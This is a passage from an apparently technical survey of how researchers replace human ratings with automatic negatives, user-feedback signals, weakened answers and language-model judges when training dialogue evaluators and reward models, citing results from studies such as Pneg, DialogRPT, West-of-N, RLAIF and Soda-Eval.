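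More recent projects also use a language model to check the replies. For *SLIDE*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 for five good replies and five hard negatives for each of several thousand conversations. They had a language model check the good replies and asked GPT-4 to replace those that failed. People then reviewed 1,200 of the finished replies and found over 98% suitable. For *DRE*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2025) extended the automatic check to the hard negatives and put the cost of generation at about $1,000, or roughly two cents per reply.

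In *ECoh*, Mendonça, Trancoso and Lavie (2024) generated more than 130,000 good and bad replies in several languages, each with an explanation. Small evaluators trained on this data detected its incoherent replies better than GPT-3.5 Turbo, their teacher model. This is a good result for small models, but they were tested on the same kind of generated replies they were trained on.

### Replacing written negatives

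Pneg tests whether generated negatives can replace written ones in training by comparing BERT evaluators trained on each kind. The table shows how often the evaluators picked the one good reply out of six.

| Hard negatives in training | Five random negatives | Five written hard negatives |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.865 | 0.674 |
| Key-sem | 0.864 | 0.842 |
| Mask-and-fill | 0.869 | 0.856 |
| Pneg | 0.867 | 0.937 |
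| Written by people | 0.870 | 0.954 |

Pneg closed 94% of the gap between an evaluator trained without hard negatives and one trained on human-written ones. Its prompts helped, because they contained examples from the same dataset as the test, whose style GPT-3 could imitate. But Pneg needed few such examples, as a separate comparison showed. The researchers drew the prompt examples from only 9 conversations, with 45 written negatives in total, instead of 9,259 conversations. The evaluator's success against hard negatives barely changed, from 0.941 to 0.938, though its success against random negatives fell from 0.877 to 0.843.

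The prompt needs at least some examples. Without any, GPT-3 produced many more false negatives, and success against hard negatives fell to 0.841.

The generated negatives also offered some protection against copying, which earned high scores in the attacks by Deriu and colleagues. The Pneg paper tested this on PersonaChat by adding a line from the conversation to the candidate replies. An evaluator trained only on random negatives found the real reply in 32% of cases, while one trained on Pneg's negatives found it in 68%. With ordinary random candidates, training on Pneg's negatives lowered the success rate from 82% to 77%.

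Some automatic negatives are much better substitutes than others. *DEAM* (2022) represents the meaning of whole conversations as a graph of who did what to whom, then changes the graph to create negatives. Evaluators trained on these negatives could also detect simpler edits to the text, but those trained on simple edits could not detect the changes in meaning.

By 2024, a large language model could identify human-written hard negatives without training on them. *Emphasising Structured Information* (2024) found that prompted language models did better on hard negatives than DEB or an evaluator trained with mask-and-fill. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, GPT-4 rejected 97.40% of the hard negatives in DailyDialog++ but accepted only 80.43% of the good replies. A much smaller evaluator trained on the dataset rejected 90.28% of the hard negatives and accepted 91.83% of the good replies.

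One conversation in the study is about the date of the Dragon Boat Festival. People rated the reply "I did not hear about that" 4.70 out of 5 on average, the small evaluator gave it 4.60, and a GPT-4-based judge gave it 2.25. The small evaluator was trained on five different good replies to each conversation, all written by people, so these replies may now be more valuable than the negatives people write.

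### Replacing ratings of real replies

Spotting bad replies made for a dataset is easier than judging the replies chatbots produce. Sai and colleagues collected replies to 100 conversations from five chatbots, and five people rated each reply from 0 to 3. The evaluators in this comparison were trained only on good replies and random negatives. BERT+DNN is a small network that uses BERT's word vectors unchanged.

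| Evaluator | Accuracy against random negatives | Pearson correlation with ratings |
|---|---|---|
| BERT+DNN | 74.67% | 0.02 |
| RUBER | 78.18% | 0.11 |
| RUBER-Large | 82.35% | 0.27 |
| DEB | 88.29% | 0.44 |

Ranking the four evaluators by accuracy put them in the right order, but accuracy was a poor measure of how useful they were. BERT+DNN classified three-quarters of the replies in the dataset correctly, yet its scores for chatbots' replies were unrelated to people's ratings. DEB's scores had a correlation of 0.44 with those ratings, which accounts for about 19% of the variation in them.

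DEB's correlation with human ratings is probably low mainly because the negatives in its training do not resemble the ways in which chatbots fail. DEB also learned from labels with only two values, while people used four, but that alone would lower the correlation only a little. If ratings of 0, 1, 2 and 3 were equally common, an evaluator that gave only yes-or-no verdicts but perfectly separated the lower two ratings from the upper two would still have a correlation of 0.89 with the ratings, far above DEB's.

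The missing grades matter more as chatbots improve. If every reply deserves a 2 or a 3, the same perfect verdicts would all be "good" and could not rank the replies.

Some newer evaluators have much higher correlations. The small evaluator in SLIDE, for example, reached 0.73 on DailyDialog++. That was an easier test than the one on which DEB reached 0.44, because the rated replies came from the dataset itself, which consists of good replies and deliberately bad ones. A high correlation is easier to reach when quality varies that widely.

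*A Systematic Evaluation of Response Selection for Open Domain Dialogue* (Hedayatnia, Jin and colleagues, 2022), from Amazon, makes the most direct comparison of automatic negatives with human judgements of real replies. It used conversations between Alexa users and a chatbot that produced candidate replies in several ways. Annotators saw all the candidates at each turn and marked every appropriate one, which gave 17,778 good and 78,273 bad replies for training.

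The researchers then replaced the bad replies with automatic negatives and trained the same BERT model on each version. The table shows how often the model's first choice was a reply people had marked as appropriate. Based on the published counts, choosing at random would succeed about 39% of the time.

| Training data | First choice appropriate |
|---|---|
| Random negatives | 48.8% |
| Random negatives, half from the same conversation | 50.6% |
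| Mask-and-fill | 53.2% |
| Replies similar to the good one | 53.3% |
| Human-labelled negatives, one good reply per turn | 62.8% |
| Human-labelled negatives, all good replies | 65.9% |

Hard negatives from a program improved on random ones by about 4 or 5 points. Human labels added another 9 or 10, even though annotators had approved the good replies used in the automatic versions, an advantage those versions would lack in practice.

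In one example of this kind of mistake, a user says that their pet is a dog. The model trained on similar replies chose "cool! what kind of pet?", while the one trained on human labels chose a reply that asked about the breed. The first reply is fluent and on topic, and its only fault is that it asks a question the user has just answered.

The human-labelled negatives had two advantages. People had judged them, and they came from the same reply generators as the test data. Hedayatnia and colleagues did not separate the two effects, and a good part of the gain may come from the shared generators. The effects are also hard to separate in practice, because a developer can collect a chatbot's real failures only after a person or another model decides which replies failed.

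Generating more negatives automatically did not close the gap either. Mask-and-fill produced an average of 28 negatives per turn, but the model trained on them did best with 10 and got worse with more. Hedayatnia and colleagues suspect that false negatives were accumulating. Their chatbot's neural replies all came from versions of GPT-2, so the gap may be a different size for current systems.

### Replacing the human test set

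Testing with automatic negatives is the cheapest alternative to a human-rated test set, but the result can depend heavily on which negatives the program happens to draw.

Sato, Akama and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Dialogue Generation Systems via Response Selection*, tested how reliably random negatives rank chatbots. Ten chatbots each had to pick the real reply out of four, and the researchers ranked the chatbots by how often they succeeded. They did this for 100 random draws of negatives and compared each ranking with one based on human ratings. The Spearman correlation averaged 0.43 but ranged from 0.06 to 0.67, so two developers using the same method could rank the same chatbots quite differently.

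For wrong answers, Sato and colleagues chose replies that shared content words with the real one, and had five people screen each reply to remove any that were acceptable. The resulting ranking of ten chatbots had a correlation of 0.48 with the ranking from human ratings, which is not distinguishable from chance with so few chatbots. Two rankings, each based on half of the human ratings, had a correlation of 0.87.

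Generated test sets can also favour evaluators related to the model that wrote them. In SLIDE, GPT-4 alone had a correlation of 0.71 on the human-written DailyDialog++, compared with 0.77 for GPT-4 combined with the small evaluator. On the two datasets that GPT-4 had extended, GPT-4 alone did better than the combination. The follow-up study, DRE, therefore did not use GPT-4 as an evaluator on those datasets and had native speakers revise the test replies.

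Eigler, Libovický and Hurych (2026), in *LLM as a Meta-Judge*, examined whether a test set could do without human ratings entirely. They asked language models to damage reference texts at six levels, from 0 for a harmless paraphrase to 5 for severe fabrication. A good evaluation measure should give lower scores to more damaged texts, so the level of damage can stand in for a human rating. The procedure has three steps:

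1. For each measure, such as BLEU or ROUGE, calculate how closely its scores follow the level of damage.
2. For the same measure, calculate how closely its scores follow human ratings of real outputs.
3. Calculate the Spearman correlation between the two lists of results. Eigler and colleagues call this the meta-correlation.

Suppose three measures have correlations of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 with the damage, and 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 with human ratings. The meta-correlation is 1 because both tests rank the measures in the same order. But the third measure scores well on the damage test even though it is nearly useless for predicting human ratings. A high meta-correlation therefore supports using the damaged texts to choose between measures, but not to decide whether the best one is good enough.

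| Task | Lowest meta-correlation | Highest meta-correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions in Czech | 0.777 | 0.956 |
| Answering questions in English (MOCHA dataset) | 0.211 | 0.872 |
| Summarising news | 0.043 | 0.833 |
| Translating English into Czech | 0.276 | 0.491 |

The range in each row comes from using different language models and prompts to damage the text. For news summaries, one model reached 0.833 and another 0.043, though both were given examples. Without human ratings, a developer could not tell which of the two they had. Eigler and colleagues say that a new task may still need a small set of human ratings to check the method.

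They did not test the method on dialogue, where a good reply may share nothing with the reference text. The method treats distance from the reference as damage, so none of its six levels represents such a reply, and an evaluator that wrongly rejected every one could still get a perfect result.

Language models can more safely supply the conversations for a test. *MEDAL* (Mendonça, Lavie and Trancoso) uses several models to generate conversations between users and chatbots in different languages, because existing test sets for dialogue evaluators are dated and cover few languages. This removes the cost of recruiting people to chat, but people still have to judge the replies if the test is to measure agreement with them.

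## Preference pairs from user behaviour or from weakened answers

Preference pairs can teach an evaluator to rank replies that are all acceptable, and a program can order a pair without anyone judging it. The program can compare how users reacted to each reply, or generate one of the replies in a way that should make it worse.

### Votes and replies on Reddit

Gao and colleagues turned Reddit users' reactions to comments into labels for a set of evaluators called DialogRPT. They measured the number of direct replies to a comment, the length of the longest exchange that followed it, and its upvotes minus its downvotes. The two measures based on replies have a Spearman correlation of 0.86. Votes have a correlation of only about 0.34 with either, perhaps because people who agree with a comment upvote it instead of replying.

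Gao and colleagues paired two replies to the same message only if they were posted within an hour of each other and the better one led by a minimum margin of net votes. They never treated a comment with more downvotes than upvotes as the better one. Suppose a post gets three comments, one at 10:00 with 40 net votes, one at 10:20 with 3, and one at 14:00 with 1. With a minimum margin of 10, the program marks the 10:00 comment as better than the 10:20 one. It ignores the 14:00 comment because it was posted more than an hour after the others.

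Comments from 2011 and 2012 gave between 22 and 41 million pairs for each measure. At 25 cents per judgement, human labels for the 41 million pairs based on votes would have cost about $10 million. The table shows how often DialogRPT and two simple methods picked the comment with more feedback in pairs from 2013. The word-based method scores a comment by the average feedback on other comments containing the same words.

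| Measure | Length alone | Words alone | DialogRPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct replies | 59.5% | 59.6% | 75.2% |
| Longest exchange | 54.3% | 58.4% | 69.5% |
| Votes | 53.1% | 57.1% | 68.3% |

DialogRPT clearly does more than reward long comments, but which reply it scores highest depends on the measure. If someone writes "I love NLP!", the reply "Me too!" scores low on all three measures. A link to a free textbook scores highest for votes. A question about how NLP works scores highest for the length of the exchange, so a chatbot trained to prolong conversations would probably ask a lot of questions.

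Gao and colleagues then had five people judge each of 1,000 pairs of machine-written replies. A weighted combination of the three evaluators agreed with people on only 63% of pairs. Agreement rose to 79% when they multiplied the combined score by the output of a classifier that estimates whether a reply looks human-written. The Reddit pairs contained only comments by people, so the three evaluators had no examples of the mistakes chatbots make.

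### A warning from a popular Reddit dataset

Stanford Human Preferences (SHP) controls for timing differently. It labels one comment as better than another on the same post if the first was written later but has a higher score. The later comment had less time to collect votes, so timing cannot explain its higher score.

Banerjee and colleagues, who compared human and synthetic data at equal cost, trained three families of language models on SHP to give helpful answers. Models in all three families did worse after this training than before, and more data did not fix this. Filtering the data did not bring results up to those from better datasets either. The filters kept only four question-and-answer forums, one pair per post, and pairs in which one comment scored more than twice as high as the other.

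Banerjee and colleagues suggest three causes:

- Reddit scores reflect visibility, humour and community norms as well as helpfulness.
- People write the comments for a forum, so a model that imitates them sounds less like an assistant.
- Models trained on SHP gave answers of more variable length than any others in the study, which suggests that the comments set an inconsistent example.

Only the first of these is about the labels. Each model learned to imitate the winning comments before it learned from the pairs, so the writing style may have caused much of the damage. An evaluator only scores replies, so the study is weaker evidence against using SHP to train one. Still, DialogRPT's 63% agreement with people suggests that popularity on Reddit is a poor guide to the quality of a chatbot's replies.

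### Feedback in chatbot logs

Developers can also collect reactions from a chatbot's own users, who may press a thumbs-up button, copy an answer, ask for a new one or complain. Some signals from users, such as the length of a conversation, are ambiguous. PARADISE counted a long conversation against a system, while the developers of Google's chatbot about animals treated it as a sign of success.

The absence of a reaction is even harder to interpret. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) points out that a user copies an answer only if two things happen: the user likes it and also acts on that. In symbols,

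P(copy) = P(like) × P(act | like)

Suppose users like 60% of answers and copy a tenth of the ones they like. They then copy 6% of all answers, and like but don't copy another 54%. A program that labelled every uncopied answer as bad would therefore be wrong on about 57% of those labels (54 out of 94).

Users' next messages contain more information. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) used them in *WildReward* to train reward models without any human preference labels. The messages came from WildChat, a public collection of conversations between users and ChatGPT. In a sample of 10,000 follow-up messages, 82% expressed no clear opinion of the previous answer, 17% were negative and only 1% were positive. Most satisfied users apparently move on to their next request without saying so.

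A language model sorted the messages into five levels, from outright rejection to explicit satisfaction, and put unclear cases in the neutral level. To find hidden approval, Peng and colleagues then counted a neutral case as positive if the user had reacted positively to a closely related answer within two turns. This added about 12,000 examples. They discarded the remaining neutral cases and kept 186,000 labelled answers.

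These labels are grades from 1 to 4 rather than pairs. The reward model estimates the probability that an answer's grade is above 1, above 2 and above 3, and the score is

score = 1 + P(above 1) + P(above 2) + P(above 3)

An answer with probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 scores 2.6. The grades mean the same thing in every conversation, so a developer can use one cut-off for unacceptable answers, which is not possible with scores learned from pairs.

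Peng and colleagues compared their larger model with eight existing reward models, most of them trained on preference pairs. Their model chose the right answer in 69.7% of pairs on the hard part of RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model can ignore style and length. The others scored between 42.1% and 62.8%. On pairs that people had judged, it scored 62.5%, in the middle of the range. On RewardBench, another widely used set of pairs, it scored 86.0%, below seven of the eight.

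Feedback from many users has an advantage over paid ratings that come mostly from a few dozen people. Peng and colleagues found that reward models were consistently better when the same amount of data came from ten times as many users.

But users also complain when a chatbot rightly refuses a dangerous request. A language model checked the negative labels for such cases and corrected 572 of them, about 0.3% of the dataset. Without the corrections, the smaller reward model scored a proper refusal above a harmful answer in only 28.5% of test pairs, and with them in 90.4%. It scored a helpful answer above a needless refusal in 97.0% of pairs without the corrections and 72.0% with them. The few hundred wrong labels had therefore trained it to score refusals low, whether or not they were justified.

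Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, trained language models on user feedback from WildChat and a similar collection. They used what users had asked for in their feedback, such as a clarification, as well as whether the feedback was positive or negative. This helped with short test questions but not with longer, more complex ones.

### Making one answer worse

In 2023 and 2024, researchers developed several methods, including ALMoST, RLCD, West-of-N and Self-Taught Evaluators, for creating pairs of answers in which they could predict the better one.

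In *Aligning Large Language Models through Synthetic Feedback* (2023), Kim, Bae and colleagues assumed that a larger model gives better answers, especially if its prompt contains more and better example conversations. For their model, ALMoST, five versions of Meta's LLaMA answered each of 10,000 requests, ranging from one with 30 billion parameters and three carefully written examples to one with 7 billion parameters and a single example. A program ranked the answers in that order, best first.

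The order was often wrong for individual pairs, so Kim and colleagues filtered them. They removed pairs in which the supposedly better answer was evasive or suspiciously short. They also trained a separate reward model on answers from Stack Exchange, a site where users vote on answers to questions, and kept only the pairs in which it ranked the two answers in the same order. About 13,000 pairs remained.

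The reward model trained on these pairs chose the more suitable answer in 76.0% of 221 test cases about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Crowd workers preferred the finished chatbot to Dolly-v2, which had learned from 15,000 examples written by people, in almost 59% of comparisons. That is a good result for data without human ratings, but it does not show how the pairs compare with human preference labels, because Dolly-v2 did not learn from preferences and started from a different language model.

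*RLCD* (Yang, Klein and colleagues, 2023) had the same model write two answers, using prompts that differed by only a word or two. One prompt described the assistant as harmless and the other described it as harmful. In one conversation, a user wants to make an insulting claim about someone. The harmless version begins "That's a bad idea for multiple reasons", and the harmful one begins "By all means, please do". The method automatically labels the harmless version as better.

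The study compared RLCD with labels from a judge model but not with human labels. People rated chatbots trained by the two methods on a scale that divides nine points between them. When a 7-billion-parameter model produced the data, RLCD led by 5.62 to 3.38 for harmlessness and 5.88 to 3.12 for helpfulness. With a 30-billion-parameter model, it led by only 4.71 to 4.29 for harmlessness and 4.51 to 4.49 for helpfulness. RLCD's contrary instruction helped most when the model was too weak to judge ordinary answers reliably.

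**The best and worst of many answers.** Pace, Mallinson and colleagues (2024), in *West-of-N*, made a direct comparison with human labels. Their method has four steps:

1. Train a preference model on half of a set of human-labelled pairs.
2. Have a language model write 64 answers to each prompt from the other half.
3. Run a tournament in which the preference model picks the best and worst of the 64.
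4. Train the final reward model on equal shares of human-labelled and new pairs.

The alternative was to use the human labels from the other half. Doubling the number of human labels typically raises accuracy by about one percentage point, while West-of-N raised it by up to 2.3 points. On summaries of Reddit posts, accuracy rose from 70.9% to 72.5%.

Choosing from many answers is essential, because a preference model makes fewer mistakes when one answer is much better than the other. When the language model wrote only two answers per prompt, the preference model had to label every pair, and accuracy fell to 70.2%.

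West-of-N also had the advantage of using answers from the language model whose answers the reward model would later score, while the human labels were for answers from other systems. New human labels for the West-of-N answers might have worked as well or better. The method depends on the quality of its initial labels, and the gains were smaller for conversations about helpfulness, where the preference model was right only 66.9% of the time.

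In *Self-Taught Evaluators*, Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024) have a language model answer the user's question normally. The model then changes the question slightly and writes a good answer to the new version, which counts as the worse answer to the original. If the user asks how to get red wine out of a carpet, for instance, the worse answer might explain how to get it out of a shirt.

The evaluator is a language model that writes out its reasoning before choosing an answer. It makes up to 15 attempts at each pair. Wang and colleagues keep one attempt that reaches the expected verdict, or drop the pair if none does. They train the evaluator on the kept attempts, then use the improved evaluator to produce the next round of training data.

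They compared this with training on HelpSteer2, a dataset of about 10,000 human annotations from Nvidia. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench.

| Training data | Overall | Hard chat | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 75.4% | 58.9% | 78.5% |
| Altered questions, five rounds | 88.3% | 84.2% | 81.0% |
| Human labels, one round | 85.6% | 70.0% | 86.7% |
| Human labels, four rounds | 87.0% | 77.2% | 85.1% |

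The automatic pairs did slightly better overall, but human labels were more useful for reasoning. A conventional reward model trained on HelpSteer2 also reached 88.8%. The automatic pairs raised agreement with people's choices on MT-Bench only from 77.8% to 78.9%, so the large gain on RewardBench overstates how much closer the evaluator came to human judgement.

### Learning from two weak models

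Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) used a simpler form of ALMoST's assumption about model size in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*. They proposed that a model can learn from the difference between two answers even if neither is better than what it could write itself. They tested this with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate evaluator.

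The researchers started with an 8-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3, an open language model. A Qwen 2.5 model with 3 billion parameters wrote every answer labelled better, one with 1.5 billion wrote every answer labelled worse, and nobody checked whether the labels were right. Training on these pairs raised the Tülu model's average score on 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4, although the larger Qwen model scored only 57.5. Training on Tülu's original preference data gave a score of 63.0. That data used answers from much larger models and GPT-4o labels that cost about $10,000.

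The method also worked on a second model, OLMo 2, whose score rose from 50.0 to 55.0. OLMo 2's original preference data gave 54.8.

Model size was a surprisingly good substitute for a judge in these experiments. Labels based on size matched GPT-4o's choice in 80.5% of pairs, and replacing them with GPT-4o's labels gave a slightly lower benchmark score, 62.9. Geng and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation based on a simple classifier. Training moves the classifier towards the stronger teacher and away from the weaker one. If the stronger teacher is closer to the truth, this movement is partly towards the truth, even when both teachers make many mistakes. The explanation fails if the teachers' mistakes line up with the classifier's own.

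Widening the quality gap between the better and worse answers helped until the gap reached about 0.55 points on a five-point scale, after which the benefit levelled off. But when a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters wrote the better answers and one with 32 or 14 billion wrote the worse ones, training left the Tülu model below its starting score. Geng and colleagues suspect that the model learned to avoid answers much better than its own.

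### When the method leaves a trace

With all these methods, an evaluator may learn to recognise how the worse answer was produced instead of what is wrong with it. Suppose a user asks whether it is safe to freeze cooked rice. The larger model writes 90 words under two headings, explaining that it is safe if you cool the rice quickly first. The smaller model writes, "No, freezing makes rice poisonous." The second answer is worse because it is false, but it is also shorter, has no headings and uses the smaller model's typical phrasing, and the label doesn't show which of these differences matters.

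If the longer answer wins in 90% of the training pairs, an evaluator that scores answers only by length can reach an average loss of 0.33, compared with 0.69 for guessing. It gives the correct order of the rice answers a probability of 0.9, so training on that pair produces a tenth of the largest possible correction and teaches it little about rice. On new pairs from the same two models, it would be right 90% of the time, but it would also score a long, false answer higher than "Yes, if you cool it quickly first."

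Geng and colleagues showed that training can greatly amplify a small difference between paired answers. They trained a model on pairs in which the better answer had three bold headings and the worse one had two. The model's average rose from 5.9 headings per answer to 81.1, with almost every word turned into a heading. When they reversed the pairs, the average fell to 1.1, and when both answers had three headings, it barely changed from 5.9.

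Contrary instructions can change an answer's tone. The harmful answer in Yang and colleagues' example is gleeful, but ordinary harmful answers are often matter-of-fact. With no special instruction, the same model calmly suggested posting the insult in a tweet. An evaluator that had learned to identify harmful answers by their glee could easily miss that one.

Altering the question leaves fewer clues to which answer is worse, because both answers are attempts at good writing. This may be why it gave Wang and colleagues a RewardBench score of 83.8%, compared with 80.7% for asking for a bad answer directly in the same setup. But the fault in the worse answer is nearly always that it addresses the wrong question, so the evaluator gets little practice at finding a mistake in an otherwise relevant calculation. This could explain the weaker results on reasoning.

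With West-of-N, the same model writes both answers under the same prompt, so the final reward model can't learn to tell them apart by their source. But the selection can pass on the preference model's biases. If that model scores long answers higher, for example, the best of 64 will tend to be long, and the final reward model will learn this bias from thousands of new examples. Pace and colleagues checked their results with GPT-4 and with a separate model trained on held-out human labels, and saw no sign that choosing from up to 64 answers exploited errors in the preference model.

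### Tests and remedies

Testing an evaluator on more pairs from the same procedure will not reveal that it relies on a shortcut, because the shortcut works on those pairs too. A simple first check is to measure how well length alone predicts the labels, as Gao and colleagues did for the Reddit pairs. If a trained evaluator predicts them hardly better than length does, it may have learned little beyond length.

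Changing the source of the bad answers makes the test harder. Gao and colleagues trained one version of their human-likeness classifier on real replies and randomly chosen ones. It preferred the real reply to a random one in 84.3% of pairs, but to a machine-written one in only 41.3%, which is worse than guessing. Adding machine-written replies to the training data raised the 41.3% to 88.0%. However, DialoGPT wrote the machine replies for both training and testing, so the classifier may simply have learned to recognise that chatbot's writing.

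RM-Bench tests style more directly, and its results show that the problem extends beyond automatic pairs. One conventional reward model that Peng and colleagues tested, with 27 billion parameters, chose the right answer in 88.9% of the easy pairs but only 42.1% of the hard ones.

Developers can also remove clues when they create the pairs. Yang and colleagues recommend keeping the two prompts as similar as possible apart from the quality in question, even if this makes the contrast weaker. To avoid discarding every pair with a shorter winner, Kim and colleagues kept a pair if the winner was longer than either the loser or the average answer to that request minus half a standard deviation. If the average is 400 characters and the standard deviation is 200, the cut-off is 300. With a loser of 500 characters, the pair is kept if the winner has 350 characters but discarded if it has 100.

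A stricter remedy is to keep equal numbers of pairs with longer and shorter winners, so that length doesn't predict the winner. If the longer answer wins in 90% of 100,000 pairs, this leaves 20,000 pairs. The smaller dataset may also contain a larger share of wrong labels, because when a large model's answer is shorter than a small model's, it may be concise or the large model may have failed on that request. A person or a judge model has to read the answers to tell which.

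## Labels from a language model acting as judge

Unlike labels based on votes or model size, a judge model's labels come from comparing the text of both replies, so they can distinguish a concise answer from a failed one. This makes them the closest automatic substitute for paid ratings. Their reliability depends on how often the model's choices match people's and whether its mistakes follow a pattern.

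### From written criteria to a trained evaluator

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, describe the procedure in detail. RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback. The researchers, who worked at Google, used its PaLM 2 language models to label pairs of replies:

1. Write the criteria. A short prompt only asks which reply is better, while a long one defines qualities such as accuracy and coherence, much like the instructions for paid raters.
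2. Show the judge the conversation and both replies, and ask it to discuss them.
3. Ask for a choice, and record the probability the judge gives to each reply.
4. Swap the order of the replies, repeat the process and average the two results.
5. Train a smaller evaluator on the averaged labels.

Suppose the judge gives reply A a probability of 0.9 when A comes first and 0.5 when it comes second. The label is then 0.7, and with *p* for the probability the evaluator gives to A,

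loss = −[0.7 log p + 0.3 log(1 − p)]

This is lowest when *p* is 0.7, which means A's score is ahead by 0.85. An uncertain verdict therefore separates the scores less than a certain one does.

A developer who wants a clear winner in every pair can instead keep only the pairs in which the same reply wins in both orders, and drop the rest as ties. This would remove 18% of pairs with the largest PaLM 2 model as judge and 56% with the smallest, because the models chose the same position both times in those pairs. Most of the dropped pairs probably contain replies of similar quality, so the evaluator would have fewer examples of fine distinctions to learn from.

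Some developers also sample several verdicts and take the majority, as Banerjee and colleagues did with 32 votes per pair. This does not always help. When Lee and colleagues averaged 16 verdicts on summaries, agreement with people fell from 78.0% to between 72.8% and 76.2%. They suspect that the model reasoned worse because it had to pick some of its words at random to give varied answers. At the prices the researchers used, 32 separate calls would cost about 91 cents, more than their estimate for a human label.

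The wording of the prompt made little difference. For helpfulness, agreement with people was 67.8% with the short prompt, 67.6% with the long one and 69.1% with the short one plus a request for reasoning. The size of the judge mattered much more. On summaries, the three sizes of PaLM 2, from largest to smallest, agreed with people in 78.0%, 73.8% and 62.7% of pairs.

The choice of model can also affect the kind of errors in the labels. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) gave ten recent models the correct answers to difficult questions and had them mark other answers. The judges were right 96.5% of the time on average, but the share of errors that came from accepting a wrong answer differed by up to 56 percentage points between models. Detailed prompts lowered that share by 29 points. Labels from two equally accurate judges can therefore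 train one evaluator to be lenient and another to be strict.

### Why train a separate evaluator

A developer could skip the last step and ask the judge for a score whenever one is needed. The main argument against this is the cost of each call. Lee and colleagues based their estimate on GPT-4's prices in 2023, which were 3 cents per 1,000 tokens (pieces of words) read and 6 cents per 1,000 written. With a prompt of 830 tokens, an explanation of 61 tokens and two calls per pair, a label cost

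2 × (830 × $0.03 + 61 × $0.06) / 1,000 = $0.057

They put a human label at $0.67, from Google's list price for labelling text.

At 6 cents each, labels for the 92,000 pairs in the researchers' summary data would cost about $5,500. Reinforcement learning needs far more scores. Their summariser went through roughly 117,000 posts eight times, which makes about 935,000 summaries if it wrote one each time. Scoring them all with a judge at 3 cents per call would cost $28,000, and every later training run would cost the same again. A small evaluator would avoid these fees, though it would still need computing power.

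A chatbot that uses an evaluator to choose its replies needs scores quickly. MILABOT had 150 milliseconds to score its candidate replies, too little time for a large model to write out its reasoning. Developers may also want scores that stay the same from year to year. They can keep a copy of a trained evaluator, but a company can change or withdraw a model that it offers over the internet. Lee and colleagues warn that this could prevent others from reproducing their results exactly.

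An evaluator trained on a judge's labels is an imperfect copy of the judge. Lee and colleagues tested this with the smallest PaLM 2 model as the judge. When they trained a summariser with a reward model built from the judge's labels, people preferred its summaries to the original model's in 68% of comparisons. When the judge scored each summary directly during training, people preferred the new summaries in 74%. When people compared the two trained summarisers with each other, they preferred the one scored directly by the judge 60% of the time.

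The researchers suggest that the reward model loses some of the judge's knowledge and goes out of date, because it learns from summaries written before reinforcement learning changes the summariser's writing. Having the judge score summaries directly is therefore attractive when the judge is small enough to run cheaply.

### From Constitutional AI to RLAIF

Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* introduced AI feedback for training chatbots in 2022. A language model compared replies using a written list of principles, and its choices became the harmlessness labels. People still provided the helpfulness labels. The resulting chatbot did better than one trained only on example replies, but Lee and colleagues point out that the study did not directly compare AI feedback with human feedback.

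*AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) compared crowd workers with language model judges on single answers to instructions. Crowd workers cost about $300 for 1,000 comparisons, while a set of language model judges cost $12. The judges agreed with the majority of three crowd workers in 65% of cases, and another crowd worker agreed with that majority in 66%.

The researchers then trained chatbots from the same starting point on 10,000 pairs and had people compare their answers with those of an OpenAI model. The original chatbot won 44% of comparisons. Training on human labels raised this to 55%, and training on GPT-4's labels raised it to 50%. GPT-4's labels therefore produced about half as much improvement as human labels, though the same money would have bought many more GPT-4 labels.

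UltraFeedback, also from 2023, is a public collection of judge labels. GPT-4 rated four answers to each of about 64,000 prompts on helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction following. Other developers could train reward models on these ratings without paying for a judge model or human raters.

The most favourable result for judges came from RLAIF. Lee and colleagues trained one reward model on human labels and another on PaLM 2's labels, then used each to train a language model.

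| Measure | Human labels | Judge labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries: people preferred the trained model to the original | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful conversation: people preferred the trained model to the original | 64% | 63% |
| Harmless conversation: replies people considered harmless | 76% | 88% |
| Reward model's agreement with people on summaries | 79.3% | 74.2% |
| Reward model's agreement with people on helpfulness | 76.0% | 67.8% |
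| Reward model's agreement with people on harmlessness | 72.1% | 69.7% |

The reward models trained on judge labels agreed less with people than those trained on human labels, yet the chatbots they produced were about as helpful and more often harmless. Some of the gap in agreement is expected, because the human labels for training and testing came from the same collection. The result also suggests that a difference of a few points in agreement poorly predicts how well an evaluator will work in training. AlpacaFarm found a clearer advantage for human labels, but its models, raters and tasks were different.

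### Soda-Eval: a judge for conversations

Mendonça, Trancoso and Lavie (2024), in *Soda-Eval*, used a judge to train evaluators specifically for dialogue. They started with Soda, a collection of conversations written by GPT-3.5. They read 100 of these themselves and found problems quite different from those of older chatbots, such as a speaker giving away a surprise party. In an earlier study of chatbots, the most common fault was irrelevant replies, which affected 48% of the material. They found almost none in Soda, but 14% of the cases they examined had problems with coherence, and 12% lacked common sense.

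Replies borrowed from other conversations do little to train an evaluator to find contradictions, which is a good reason to use a language model as a judge. Mendonça and colleagues asked GPT-4 to list the problems in each reply and then rate it from 1 to 5. It rated 122,648 replies in 10,000 conversations at about 13 cents per conversation, or $1,300 in total. They estimate that human ratings would cost 30 cents per reply, which comes to nearly $37,000.

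Volunteers from the researchers' laboratory checked samples of GPT-4's work. On average, they considered 86% of its judgements about problems correct, although they often disagreed with one another (kappa 0.36). Five of them also rated 100 replies. GPT-4's ratings had a Spearman correlation of 0.73 with the five volunteers' average ratings, compared with 0.75 for the individual volunteers' ratings.

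After the volunteers saw GPT-4's list of problems and could revise their ratings, the correlation between their ratings and GPT-4's rose from 0.73 to 0.82. The list may have helped them notice problems they had missed. But seeing a model's suggestions also biases annotators towards its labels, so 0.73 is the better evidence.

About 86,000 of the replies served as training data for small open models. The table shows the models' Spearman correlations with GPT-4's ratings and with human ratings from two older collections, before and after training.

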